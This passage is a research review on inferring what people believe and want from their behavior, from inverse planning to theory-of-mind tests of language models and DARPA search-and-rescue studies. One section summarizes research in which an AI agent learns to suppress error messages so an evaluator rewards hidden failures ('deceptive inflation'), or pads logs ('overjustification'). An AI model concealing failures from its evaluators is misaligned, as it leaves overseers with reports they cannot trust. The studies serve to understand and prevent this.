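Even if the observer excludes the three absurd pairings, another false account still fits the woman's behavior. It reverses both the goal and the planner in the true account, so that she wants to avoid finding the key but is so bad at avoiding it that she looks first where she thinks it is. This reversal adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so simplicity barely counts against it.

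Later observations can't distinguish the two hypotheses either. The follow-up post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that two hypotheses with the same predictions always keep the same relative probability. Either one is good enough for forecasting the woman's movements, but the difference matters for helping her, because a robot acting on the hypothesis that she hates the right drawer might block her way to it.

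Yet people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behavior. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody could have learned them from observation alone. Their result therefore doesn't rule out inferring beliefs from behavior, but it means that every successful inference relies on assumptions about people that the behavior can't confirm.

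### What narrows the possibilities

The most direct remedy is to study people whose goal is already known. A professional tennis player who is serving wants to win the game, so an analyst can safely set the reward at 1 for winning it and 0 for losing it. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, used records of whether top players served to the receiver's left, right or body to calculate that most elite servers could win significantly more often with a different mix of serves. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that when the goal is fixed and the server's possible beliefs are restricted in some ways, an analyst can learn from such data how the server thinks each direction affects the chance of winning. In the drawer example, the analyst could fix the goal by asking the woman to fetch the key.

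Economists have more often made assumptions about beliefs instead. Under "rational expectations", they assume that people's beliefs about the future match the real probabilities, then infer what people want. This method can't detect false beliefs because it assumes people have none.

Observing the same person in several situations also helps. If somebody moves the charger to the left drawer and tells the woman, she will go left if she wants the charger, and right if she wants the key and thinks it is in the right drawer. The economists' survey cites a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to recover a person's goal, up to a constant, if actions have different enough consequences in each.

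People seem to reason this way too. In the paper that introduced inverse planning, Baker and colleagues showed sixteen observers a mouse running to a piece of cheese from four starting places, always through the same unmarked spot. In one condition all four paths were direct, while in the other the mouse took a detour to reach the spot on every run after the first. After the first run, which was the same in both conditions, observers expected the mouse to take a direct route next time. Those who saw the detours became more confident with each one that it would go through the spot again. The first run fitted a mouse that wanted only the cheese as well as one that also wanted to pass through the spot, but the detours fitted only the second goal well.

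Observing a person in more situations doesn't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, though. Cao and colleagues' kind of proof requires a known planner, and without one, the three absurd pairings can fit what the person does in any number of situations.

A third option is to ask. Manski's remedy is to measure expectations directly, by having people state how probable they think an event is, rather than inferring their expectations from their choices. The woman could settle the matter in a few words if she knows what she thinks and is willing to say it.

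An observer that can't ask people has to assume something about how they err, such as softmax choice or limited planning. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a promising attempt in which a program first assumes that people are nearly rational, then adjusts its planner to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. But the observer also needs to know what happens if its assumption is wrong.

### When the model of the person is wrong

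Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistaken assumptions still lead to the right goal when inferring goals from behavior, which machine learning calls inverse reinforcement learning. If the observer assumes that people always choose the best action, the inference is reliable only when that assumption is exactly right. If the observer assumes softmax choice instead, people's mistakes can follow some other pattern and the observer will still infer a goal with the right best actions, as long as people choose those actions more often than any others. A wrong value of β doesn't make the inferred goal wrong either.

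Two other errors are more serious. One is about discounting, which is how much less a person values a reward the longer she has to wait for it, and the other is about what her actions lead to. No standard model guarantees the right goal if either assumption is off. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even nearly correct assumptions don't guarantee a nearly correct goal, although in 2022 they had expected such assumptions to be enough. On their scale, two goals are 0 apart if they rank all courses of action alike, and about 0.5 apart if they are almost unrelated. However small the error in the discount rate or in the assumed consequences, the inferred goal is in some cases about 0.5 away from the true one.

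These are worst cases, and the proof does not show how often they occur. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some goals in advance might remove them. The second kind of error is very common in one respect, because it occurs whenever the person has a false belief about how something works and the observer doesn't allow for it. Suppose there is a charger in each drawer, but the woman wrongly believes that the near drawer is jammed, so she walks three steps to the far drawer instead of one step to the near one. An observer who assumes she knows that both drawers open will probably conclude that she wants something found only in the far drawer.

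An observer can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing among. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues, who found that this mistake can lead the observer to infer badly wrong goals. Someone who takes the stairs because she hasn't noticed the elevator looks like someone who prefers stairs.

The good news about β applies only to goals. Estimates of how strongly a person believes something are more sensitive to errors in β. Let q be the probability that the woman gives to the key being on the right. Trying the right drawer first then takes her, on average, 6 − 8q more steps than trying the left one first. Suppose she is certain that the key is on the right (q = 1) but careless, with a β of 0.5. If she faced the same choice many times, she would go right first 73% of the time. An observer who assumes a β of 1 can explain that figure only if the difference is −1 step,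 which gives q = 0.875. The observer has mistaken carelessness for doubt, and more data would only increase the observer's confidence in the wrong estimate.

### Evaluators who saw only part of what happened

Developers train AI systems partly on human feedback. An evaluator picks the better of two pieces of a system's work, and a learning program infers what people value from many such choices. The usual method assumes that the evaluator saw everything the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the evaluator saw only part of it.

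In the paper's main example, an AI agent has to install graphics software, and the evaluator reads only the log. A failed installation normally leaves an error message in the log, but the agent can suppress it. A log with no error message could therefore mean that the agent hid a failure or that it never attempted the installation. An evaluator who thinks the second is more likely will prefer this log to one with an error, because he would rather the agent left the computer alone than tried and failed. If the agent did hide a failure, the learning program assumes that he saw it do so, so it infers that he likes hidden failures, and training then teaches the agent to hide them.

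A suspicious evaluator creates the opposite problem. In a second example, the software gives no message when the installation succeeds. An evaluator who suspects that the agent skipped the job marks it down for a silent log, so the agent learns to produce long, detailed logs that he would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call the outcome in the first example "deceptive inflation" and the outcome in the second "overjustification". They compared a system that is ideal by the evaluator's feedback but not by his real values with one that is ideal by his values but not by his feedback. They proved that if the same events always look the same to the evaluator, the first system will show at least one of the two outcomes relative to the second.

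An obvious fix is to give the learning program the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated evaluator in four versions of the two examples. The standard method never found the best behavior, while the method that used his beliefs found it in three of the four. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because his feedback did not fully determine his values even when the program was given his exact beliefs. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had turned error messages off, so the feedback shows only the average value of these two outcomes, weighted by how likely he thinks each is. If he thinks they are equally likely and the average is 5, his feedback fits values of 0 and 10 as well as it fits 5 and 5.

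When the feedback does determine the evaluator's values, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. This is a better result than Skalse and Abate's, but it requires a nearly correct description of what the evaluator would believe after seeing each possible log, which nobody could write out for a real task.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to make the requirement more realistic. They assume that evaluators form beliefs about a few features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball, rather than imagining complete sequences of events. The example comes from an early experiment in which evaluators watched a simulated hand on video. Sometimes the hand only appeared to be holding the ball because it was in front of it, and the evaluators gave it credit. A program given the evaluators'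 beliefs could apply that credit to grasping the ball, which is what they meant to reward.

This works fully only if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough from one video to the next. If he thinks the hand moved smoothly in exactly the videos where he thinks it grasped the ball, no one can tell from his feedback which of the two he values. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when his beliefs, across everything he is shown, cover all the combinations of features that can occur. They also show that the program doesn't need an exact copy of his beliefs if its own description can represent them, and they suggest building that description from a large AI model. The work is theoretical so far, and they have not tested the proposal with real evaluators.

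### Concealment and poker

The people in the examples so far had no reason to mislead anyone. But a woman who knows the key is in the right-hand drawer, and wants to hide this from the observer, can walk two extra steps to open the left one first. If informed and uninformed people act alike, whether on purpose or not, the behavior is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the posterior equals the prior. People can also try to hide what they know on memory tests.

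Concealment is often only partial, and poker shows how to calculate with it. Let p be the probability that a player has a strong hand, and suppose that she always bets when she has one. When her hand is weak she bets anyway at a rate b, which is to say that she bluffs. The probability of a bet is then p for the strong hands plus (1 − p)b for the weak ones, and Bayes' rule gives:

probability of a strong hand after a bet = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)b)

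| How often she bets on a weak hand (b) | Strong hand after a bet, if p = 0.5 | Strong hand after a bet, if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A bet from a player who never bluffs shows that her hand is strong. The figures in the bottom row are the priors because a player who bets on every hand reveals nothing by betting. A player who sometimes bluffs still reveals a weak hand when she declines to bet, because under these assumptions she always bets with a strong one.

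An opponent who doesn't know b can't use the formula. With p = 0.5, he can conclude from a bet only that the probability of a strong hand is between 0.5 and 1. Poker programs therefore estimate how a player behaves as well as what she holds. *Bayesian Poker* (Korb, Nicholson and Jitnah, 2013) describes a program built on a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each link between variables represents the probability of one given the other. The network links the player's hidden hand to how she plays, and the program revises its estimate of her play as it gains experience with her.

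*Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) separates uncertainty about the game from uncertainty about the player's strategy. The rules determine how likely each deal is. The program starts with a prior over the player's possible strategies and updates it as it watches the player. The researchers demonstrated this on a simplified version of poker and then on Texas hold'em, using a more informed prior for the full game.

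Poker is an easy setting in which to infer what someone knows. In Texas hold'em, the 1,326 possible two-card starting hands are a complete list of hypotheses about what a player holds. All of them are equally likely before anyone sees a card, so each has a prior probability of 1/1,326. Everyone is trying to win chips, which removes most of the trade-off between explaining a player's behavior by her beliefs and explaining it by her goals. Players show their cards at the end of some hands, which gives the program ground truth for estimating b, although a player who folds usually keeps hers hidden.

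Everyday life offers much less of this. Suppose half of an audience follows an explanation and everyone who follows it nods, but nine in ten of those who are lost also nod, out of politeness. By the same formula, a nod raises the probability that someone has followed from 0.50 to only 0.53. To calculate this, a speaker would have to know how often lost people nod, and most speakers never find out who was lost.

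## Tests on invented scenes: human observers and language-model benchmarks

In many tests of inverse planning, researchers draw a scene, ask people what the character in it believes, and measure how closely a program's answers match theirs. Tests for language models usually have an answer key instead, but their characters are also fictional, so neither kind of test compares a program's answers with what a real person believed.

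### The food-truck experiments

For the first of two experiments, Baker and colleagues made short animations that varied which trucks had come to campus, where the building stood, where the student started and which route he took. They analyzed 73 of these scenes. Sixteen people from an MIT volunteer pool watched them and rated, on seven-point scales, how much the student liked each truck. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before setting out, that the parking spot behind the building held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The display marked everything the student could see at each step, so participants didn't have to work out his line of sight.

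The program's ratings correlated with the volunteers' average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. To avoid overstating the match, Baker and colleagues repeatedly fitted the program's settings to some of the scenes and calculated the correlation on the others.

The scenes fall into seven types. In one, for example, the student goes straight to the near truck, and in another he looks behind the building and comes back. When the researchers averaged the ratings within each type, the correlations rose to 0.97 and 0.91. Small changes in layout within a type affected what people thought the student believed, but hardly affected what they thought he wanted. The program predicted these finer differences much less accurately, and its correlation with the belief ratings was only 0.28 after allowing for the type of scene.

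Baker and colleagues also tried two versions of the program, each missing one part, and a formula that used only the direction of the student's movement. The table's last column is for the second experiment, whose questions were about hidden food carts.

| Program | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
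| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Formula based on movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Both cut-down versions still did fairly well on desires, but on beliefs they were close to useless.

The formula is a problem for inverse planning because it did as well as the full program on beliefs. In these scenes, a student who sets off for the far spot probably expects to find something there, so his direction alone reveals much of what he believes. His direction is a poorer guide to what he wants. When he ends up at the Korean truck, his last steps suggest that he wanted Korean food, but people infer that he wanted Mexican. The first experiment is still good evidence that people weigh beliefs and desires together.

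In the second experiment, 176 people online saw a map that showed a person's path but not the food carts. They knew that he preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed, and that he would search until he found the best open cart. For each of 19 paths, they rated how likely each of the six possible arrangements of the carts was. On one path, he sees the north spot, walks until he can see the west spot, and returns to the north. Nearly everyone concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and that the Afghan cart was in the west but closed. If the Colombian cart had been in the west, he would have gone on to look for the Afghan cart in the east.

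The program reached the same conclusion. It also matched people's uncertainty about the longest path, in which he looked north, west and east before returning west. People were less sure about this path than the shorter one because several combinations of open and closed carts could explain it. With only 19 paths, the correlations for the other three programs are very uncertain, but each one's range lies entirely below the full program's.

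Nobody could check these inferences against what a real person had seen or believed, because Baker and colleagues made the paths by listing the orders in which someone could visit the three spots. The correlation of 0.91 means that the program attributes percepts and beliefs much as people do, but it does not show that the program or the people would be right about a real person looking for lunch.

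### Statements about belief

The maze study that Ying and colleagues used to test their program makes it possible to measure this difference between matching people's judgments and being right. A player has to reach one of four gems, some behind locked doors, and the keys are in two or three closed boxes. One hundred people each watched nine of the 18 mazes. At several points they ticked the gems the player might be after and rated two statements about what he believed was in the boxes.

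Inverse planning correlated with people's ratings at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for belief statements. A simpler program, which assumed that the player ignores keys and always moves closer to his gem, scored 0.17 and 0.04. Unlike in the food-truck scenes, a crude rule about movement failed completely on beliefs, probably because a player who needs a key often has to walk away from his gem to get it.

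These scenes have a correct answer in a sense, because the researchers decided that the player knows what is in every box. Ying and colleagues therefore included an "omniscient observer" that also knew, so it was never wrong about what the player believed. Its judgments had a correlation of 0.64 with people's. People could not see into the boxes, so disagreeing with it was not a mistake on their part. A program that also cannot see into the boxes scores much higher on this measure than one that is always right about the player's beliefs.

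People's ratings also departed from Bayes' rule, because people seemed to ignore the higher starting probability of "or" statements. They gave a statement a high rating only when the player's actions had provided evidence for it. When Ying and colleagues gave every arrangement of keys the same starting probability, the program's correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.86. If all arrangements really were equally likely, this version would give more accurate probabilities despite its lower correlation.

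### What an agent has seen

In *Modeling Surprise in a Physically Grounded Joint Inference*, Chen, Chung and colleagues (2024) tested whether a program can keep track of what an agent has been able to see. They adapted the idea from a study of infants, who can't answer questions but whose surprise psychologists can measure. Each test consists of two 3D animations. In the first, an agent chooses one of two objects. In the second, it can see both and chooses either the same object or the other one. People rate how surprising the second choice is.

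The first animation comes in three versions:

- The agent sees both objects throughout.
- A barrier hides one object from it the whole time.
- It sees both objects, and then barriers drop and hide one of them.

In the second version, the agent may have taken the object only because it didn't know about the other one, so a later switch should be less surprising. In the third version, the agent also can't see the other object but knows it's there, so a switch should be as surprising as in the first.

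The 84 participants responded as this reasoning predicts. So did the researchers' program, POPKI, which uses inverse planning to infer what the agent prefers, sees and knows. Chen and colleagues measured how much more surprising people found a changed choice than a repeated one. POPKI's values for this difference correlated with people's at 0.85, compared with 0.38 for a neural network trained on 360 similar animations. In 10 of the 24 pairs, the network rated the repeated choice as more surprising.

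The comparison favored POPKI in some ways, since the researchers gave it the objects' exact positions and set one of its constants by hand to suit the data. Its figures for the first and third versions were also nearly all the same, so the 0.85 mostly reflects the difference between those and the second. Still, the network had passed earlier tests in which agents could see everything. It failed when an agent's choice could result from either ignorance or preference, which is the case that matters for inferring knowledge.

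### Language models and their answer keys

Researchers usually test language models with stories and multiple-choice questions, so they can count right answers instead of calculating correlations. The answer key records what the story's writer meant the character to believe, and writers make mistakes. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, mention that other researchers had to correct errors in BigToM, a set of AI-written stories, and replace objects and places in another benchmark because some defied common sense.

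Early results for language models were compared with children's. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), the psychologist Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3.5 answered 93% of false-belief questions correctly, about as many as a nine-year-old. Kosinski later had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds on these. GPT-4 is the stronger model but matched younger children, so these ages depend heavily on the test. In other comparisons from the same period, GPT-4 did better than people at understanding irony but scored about ten points below them on ToMBench, a broader set of questions.

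The AutoToM results that Zhang and colleagues published in early 2025 are more useful for comparing methods. AutoToM uses a language model to supply the hypotheses and probabilities for inverse planning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it covers | AutoToM | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Stories like the Sally-Anne test | 88.3 | 77.0 | 71.9 |
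| BigToM | What a character sees, believes and does | 86.9 | 82.4 | 86.3 |
| MMToM-QA | Beliefs and goals of a person moving about a home | 75.5 | 44.0 | 50.8 |
| MuMA-ToM | What people in a home think about each other | 81.4 | 63.6 | 62.2 |
| Hi-ToM | Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs | 72.5 | 50.0 | 57.5 |
| Average | | 80.9 | 63.4 | 65.8 |

AutoToM runs on GPT-4o, so the difference between the first two columns of figures comes from the method. The difference is largest on MMToM-QA, where the system must reason backward from a long series of actions, and smallest on BigToM, whose stories are short. MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM include video, but the researchers converted it to text and gave every system the same text. A version of AutoToM with hand-chosen variables averaged 82.7%, hardly better than the automatic version.

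None of the models in the table was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models became common in 2025, and de Haan and colleagues found from published results that they mostly beat older models on such benchmarks, though GPT-4o sometimes did about as well. The difference was greatest on FANToM, which gives credit only if a model correctly answers every question of a given type about a conversation. AutoToM's lead over GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with a current reasoning model used on its own.

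### Stories with small changes

Critics have doubted from the start that right answers to such stories mean much. The classic stories and their answers are widely available online, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so models have probably been trained on them. The psychologist Tomer Ullman tested this suspicion in 2023 by changing details that should change the answer. In one classic story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered "chocolate".

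De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories on the same principles, because Ullman's own might since have entered the training data. In one of them, Jake puts toys into a shoe box, closes it and writes a label on it himself. He looks at the box and reads "nike shoes". Jake should believe the box contains toys, since he packed it. Anthropic's Claude, with its reasoning switched off, answered that he would believe the label, and called the story a classic example of how labels mislead people. When the researchers asked "Why?", it corrected itself.

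There were 14 stories, two for each of seven kinds of change. On five of these kinds, Claude with reasoning scored 10 out of 10, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini scored 9, GPT-5 scored 8.5, and Claude without reasoning scored 7. Ullman's objection that trivial changes break the models' performance is therefore much weaker for reasoning models.

It still holds for the other two kinds of change, on which every model failed nearly every time. In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. Lin moves it to a suitcase and leaves too, and then Adu comes back. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But the top of the chest is in plain view, so Adu will see at once that the flower is gone. De Haan and colleagues suspect that a reader has to picture the room to notice this. A hurried reader might miss it too, so the story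 may test attention as much as theory of mind.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models more reliably find right answers that older models found only sometimes, but have not acquired a new way of thinking about minds. Claude's correction about the shoe box is consistent with this conclusion. Some mistakes had little to do with thinking about minds. For example, DeepSeek R1 once mistook a statement it was supposed to judge, that Jake was delighted with the box, for part of the story.

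Models might also produce the right answers from word patterns alone. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) examined this possibility with 41 models that anyone can download. According to the summary in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), larger models were more sensitive to what a character knew, but the statistics of language did not fully explain how people respond to the same stories.

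### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they do

Another objection is that models can state what a character believes without using that belief to predict or judge the character's actions. The SimpleToM benchmark tests this with three questions about each story, each with two possible answers. In one example, a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. The questions are whether she knows the milk is sour, whether she will pay for it or complain, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable.

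Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave these questions to three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about what characters knew, but only 28.9% of those on predicting their behavior and 26.2% of those on judging it. The model wasn't guessing, even though its average was 51.5%, because guessing would have scored about 50% on each kind of question. Its 28.9% on predicting behavior suggests that it was following a wrong rule, perhaps that people act on whatever the reader knows.

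Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised its score for predicting behavior to 63.2%, so its failures came largely from not using an answer it could already give. Showing it a solved question from a similar story raised that score to a similar level (66.0%) but lowered its score for judging behavior to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues caution that such gains don't prove the model already had the necessary knowledge, since the help may have supplied some of it. The models are also far smaller than the leading ones. The older GPT-4 had the same weakness, scoring about 15% on the judgment questions, according to Yin and colleagues.

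*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) tested larger models by having them act. Two or more AI agents share a simulated home, but each can enter only some of the rooms and send only a few messages. In one task, only one agent knows which cabinet an object belongs on, and its partners have to put it there. The agent has to realize that they don't know, and tell them in time. In one run the paper describes, it told them only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong cabinet. At the end of each run, the researchers also asked the agents direct questions, such as what state one of them thought the fridge was in.

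The benchmark has a standard and a hard set of tasks. The table shows the percentage of the time that four of the seven models completed the tasks and correctly answered the questions about knowledge.

| Model | Standard: task | Standard: questions | Hard: task | Hard: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
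| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

On the hard set, no model completed any task on all three attempts, although the seven models answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. Juneja and colleagues take this as evidence that models can report what their partners know but can't reliably act on it. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information, so trouble finding their way around the home doesn't explain the failures. Of 40 failures they examined by hand, 37 came from poor coordination, such as withholding a fact or asking a partner to act in a room it couldn't enter.

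But EnactToM's method of building tasks exaggerates the gap. An AI system wrote new tasks after seeing examples, and for the hard set, 90% of the examples were tasks that leading models had failed to complete. This method will find tasks on which models act badly, however well they act on others. For the standard set the share was 80%, and both Gemini models completed those tasks more often than they answered the questions correctly. Completing a task is also imperfect evidence of theory of mind, because agents can get the objects into the right places without knowing what their partners know. The objection holds for small models on SimpleToM, but EnactToM does not show that leading models generally answer better than they act.

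### Playing against an opponent

Yin and colleagues object that in theory-of-mind tests a model answers questions about a fixed scene as an outside observer, whereas people use theory of mind while dealing with someone who responds. Strategy games partly address this objection. They also require a player to infer thoughts from behavior, which most stories do not, because the player sees only the opponent's moves.

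Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, compared 251 people with several language models in two such games. They ran the models between August and October 2025. The opponents were computer programs whose depth of reasoning the researchers set. A level 0 opponent ignores the other player's thinking. A level 1 opponent predicts the other player's next move from earlier ones, and a level 2 opponent also accounts for the other player trying to predict its moves in this way.

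In the first game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer who reasons at level 2 chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people (0.53 per round against 0.55). GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek earned much less. All three improved when the researchers told them to predict the employer's move before choosing, and GPT-4.1 then matched people.

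These gains are weaker evidence of insight than they seem. GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance, but DeepSeek's were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, yet both of those models still earned far more than before. They may have earned more partly because they became less predictable. DeepSeek changed its choice from one round to the next in 39% of rounds with the instruction and almost never without it.

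The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with letters in place of the usual names because models tend to respond to those names in habitual ways. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three levels of opponent, and DeepSeek scored lower than people. As opponents became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse while GPT-5 did better. Sohail and colleagues also used a model of the players' choices to estimate what each player had concluded about the opponent. By this estimate, GPT-5's conclusions were more accurate than people's at every level.

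This is the clearest above-human result in any of these tests, and it contradicts the claim that language models can only comment on stories. But people had three seconds for each move, while the models' prompts included a record of earlier choices. The opponents also followed fixed rules, so a player could do well by detecting a pattern in their moves, without attributing beliefs to them.

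## Experiments in which the researchers knew what each person knew

In the cleanest tests on real people, researchers choose at random who gets the knowledge, so those who have it and those who don't are alike on average in everything else. If the better players were the ones who knew a fact, a system could do well just by recognizing skill. Tests of students have this problem, because students who know more usually differ in other ways too.

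The ground truth is still imperfect, because besides forgetting what the researchers told them, people can work out what nobody told them.

Much of this work comes from DARPA's *ASIST* (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams), a US military research program that aimed to build AI teammates that could infer what their human partners know. In its experiments, people playing the video game Minecraft searched a collapsed office building for victims to rescue.

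### One player and a beeping device

In *Inferring Knowledge from Behavior in Search-and-rescue Tasks*, Yang, Anderson and colleagues (2021) analyzed 54 players who each had ten minutes to earn as many points as possible by treating victims. Yellow victims had worse injuries, took 15 seconds to treat and were worth 30 points. Green victims took 7.5 seconds and were worth 10. At the door of each room, a device beeped twice if there was at least one yellow victim inside, once if there were only green ones, and not at all if there were no victims. All the players heard the beeps, but the researchers told only 18 of them what the beeps meant.

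To save computation, the model applies inverse planning only to a player's choice of which room to enter next each time she leaves one. It scores each room by the points she could expect there per unit of time spent walking and treating victims. It calculates one set of scores for a player who understands the beeps and another for a player who doesn't, then converts the scores into probabilities using a softmax choice rule (β = 5).

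Suppose two rooms are equally close, and the player has heard two beeps at one door and silence at the other. If she understands the beeps, she will nearly always choose the room with the beeps. If she doesn't, and has no other reason to prefer either room, she is equally likely to choose each. Choosing the room with the beeps therefore roughly doubles the odds that she understands them, and choosing the silent room makes it very unlikely that she does. The model combines the evidence from all her choices with a prior that matches the true proportions, one informed player for every two uninformed.

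| | Model inferred "informed" | Model inferred "uninformed" |
|---|---|---|
| 18 informed players | 13 | 5 |
| 36 uninformed players | 14 | 22 |

The model classified 35 of the 54 players correctly (65%). The simplest baseline, answering "uninformed" for every player, would have classified 36 correctly (67%), so the model did not beat it on overall accuracy.

The players' choices still revealed something about what they knew. If the two groups were the same size and the model kept the same success rate in each, it would score 67%. Always answering "uninformed" would score 50%, because it would misclassify every player who understood the beeps. Yang and colleagues report an odds ratio of 3.98, so the odds of the model answering "informed" were about four times as high for informed players as for uninformed ones. A relationship this strong would be unlikely to arise by chance if the model's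 answers had nothing to do with what players knew (p = 0.04).

The model's inferences are too weak to rely on for any one person. Of the 27 players it labeled informed, 13 (48%) were, compared with 33% of all players. An assistant that skipped its explanation for all 27 would leave 14 of them without information they needed.

A Bayesian model with the right prior and an accurate forward model should, on average, at least match the baseline, because it gives the more common answer when the evidence is weak. This model classified one fewer player correctly than the baseline, which may be due to chance. But it labeled half of the players informed when only a third were, so it probably gave their choices too much weight. Uninformed players can choose good rooms by luck, and some may have worked out what the beeps meant.

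### Human observers of the same game

*Establishing Human Observer Criterion in Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence Agents* (Huang, Freeman and colleagues, 2023) examines whether people can do better. It appears to use the same experiment, with 57 players who each completed three missions. One third of the players learned what the beeps meant and how the two kinds of victims compared in points and treatment time, one third learned only about the victims, and one third learned neither. The groups averaged 398, 366 and 342 points respectively, so the training affected how people played.

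Three graduate students who had helped run the experiment watched recordings of the players' screens, judged which training each player had received, and predicted which kind of victim the player would rescue next. They could pause a recording but not replay it. Three AI systems did the same tasks using survey answers and time-stamped logs of the players' actions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would identify the training correctly about 33% of the time.

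| | Training | Next rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Human observers, average | 61.7 | 67.3 |
| System 6 (method not named) | 64 | 76 |
| System 3 (neural network) | 74.7 | 70.4 |
| System 7 (dynamic Bayesian network) | 80 | 96 |

A dynamic Bayesian network is a Bayesian network, like the one in the poker program, whose variables change over time.

Some of the observers' mistakes show how the same behavior can fit different states of knowledge. One player who had learned neither fact rescued only yellow victims until the five-minute mark, and an observer concluded that the player knew how many points they were worth. The player may have done so only because yellow victims die after five minutes. Another player had learned both facts but spent the first mission rescuing victims as they came, and started using the facts only in the second.

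Observers could also hear players say what they would do next, but these statements were sometimes misleading. Huang and colleagues describe a player who said "yellow" and then rescued a green victim. Some players later explained such choices by saying that a victim they passed might be hard to find again.

Knowledge can affect how people move as well as where they go. In *Human prior knowledge estimation from movement cues for information-based control*, Krzysiak and Butail (2024) had 29 people use a small robot's camera to steer it through an unfamiliar laboratory and find a stuffed toy. In each trial, participants had a map of the room, information about the toy's likely location, both or neither. The robot traveled farthest when they had neither, and it stood still for a larger share of the time when they had no map than when they had both. All participants did the trials in the same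 order, starting with no information and ending with both kinds, so practice may explain some of the difference.

In the last trial, the marked location was wrong for about half of the participants. Krzysiak and Butail grouped these participants' movements up to that location with those of participants who had the right one. This seems reasonable, because someone with a false belief about where the toy is should behave like someone with a true belief until she reaches the place where she expects to find it. An observer could tell them apart earlier only by knowing where the toy really was.

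### Three players with conflicting instructions

In ASIST's second experiment, 64 teams of three each played two 15-minute missions. *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of knowledge that the researchers assigned. Each player had an incomplete map of the victims and rubble. All three maps covered one part of the building, each map also covered a part that the other two left out, and some areas were on none of the maps.

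Players also carried numbered blocks, which they could leave by a door as a message to their teammates. In two players' instructions, block 1 meant "no victim here" and block 2 meant "regular victim here". The third player's instructions reversed these meanings, and nobody warned the players that their instructions might differ (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2023, *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*). If a teammate left block 1 outside an empty room, the third player would therefore falsely believe there was a victim inside.

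Six AI systems and a few human observers each made four kinds of judgment:

- Which player had which map. There are six ways to give three maps to three people, so a guess is right one time in six.
- Which player had the reversed instructions. This could be any of the three, so a guess is right one time in three.
- Whether that player would enter a room after seeing a teammate's block. This is a version of the Sally-Anne test with real people, and the comparison was with random yes-or-no answers. Always giving the more common answer would have been a harder baseline to beat.
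- The team's final score.

The AI systems used very different methods, including POMDPs, neural networks and programs that built stories to explain the team's behavior. Freeman and colleagues tested them on 24 missions that the developers could not use for training. The systems beat guessing in nearly all cases, but people outscored every system on all four measures. Averaged across the measures, people scored 0.47 above guessing and the systems 0.35. The systems trailed people most on the reversed instructions and the room predictions, the two measures that involved false beliefs.

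As a mission went on and players put down more blocks, the systems got better at working out who had the reversed instructions, but they did not reliably get better at working out who had which map. Other researchers in the program found that players often didn't use their maps, in which case their behavior would give little evidence of which map they had.

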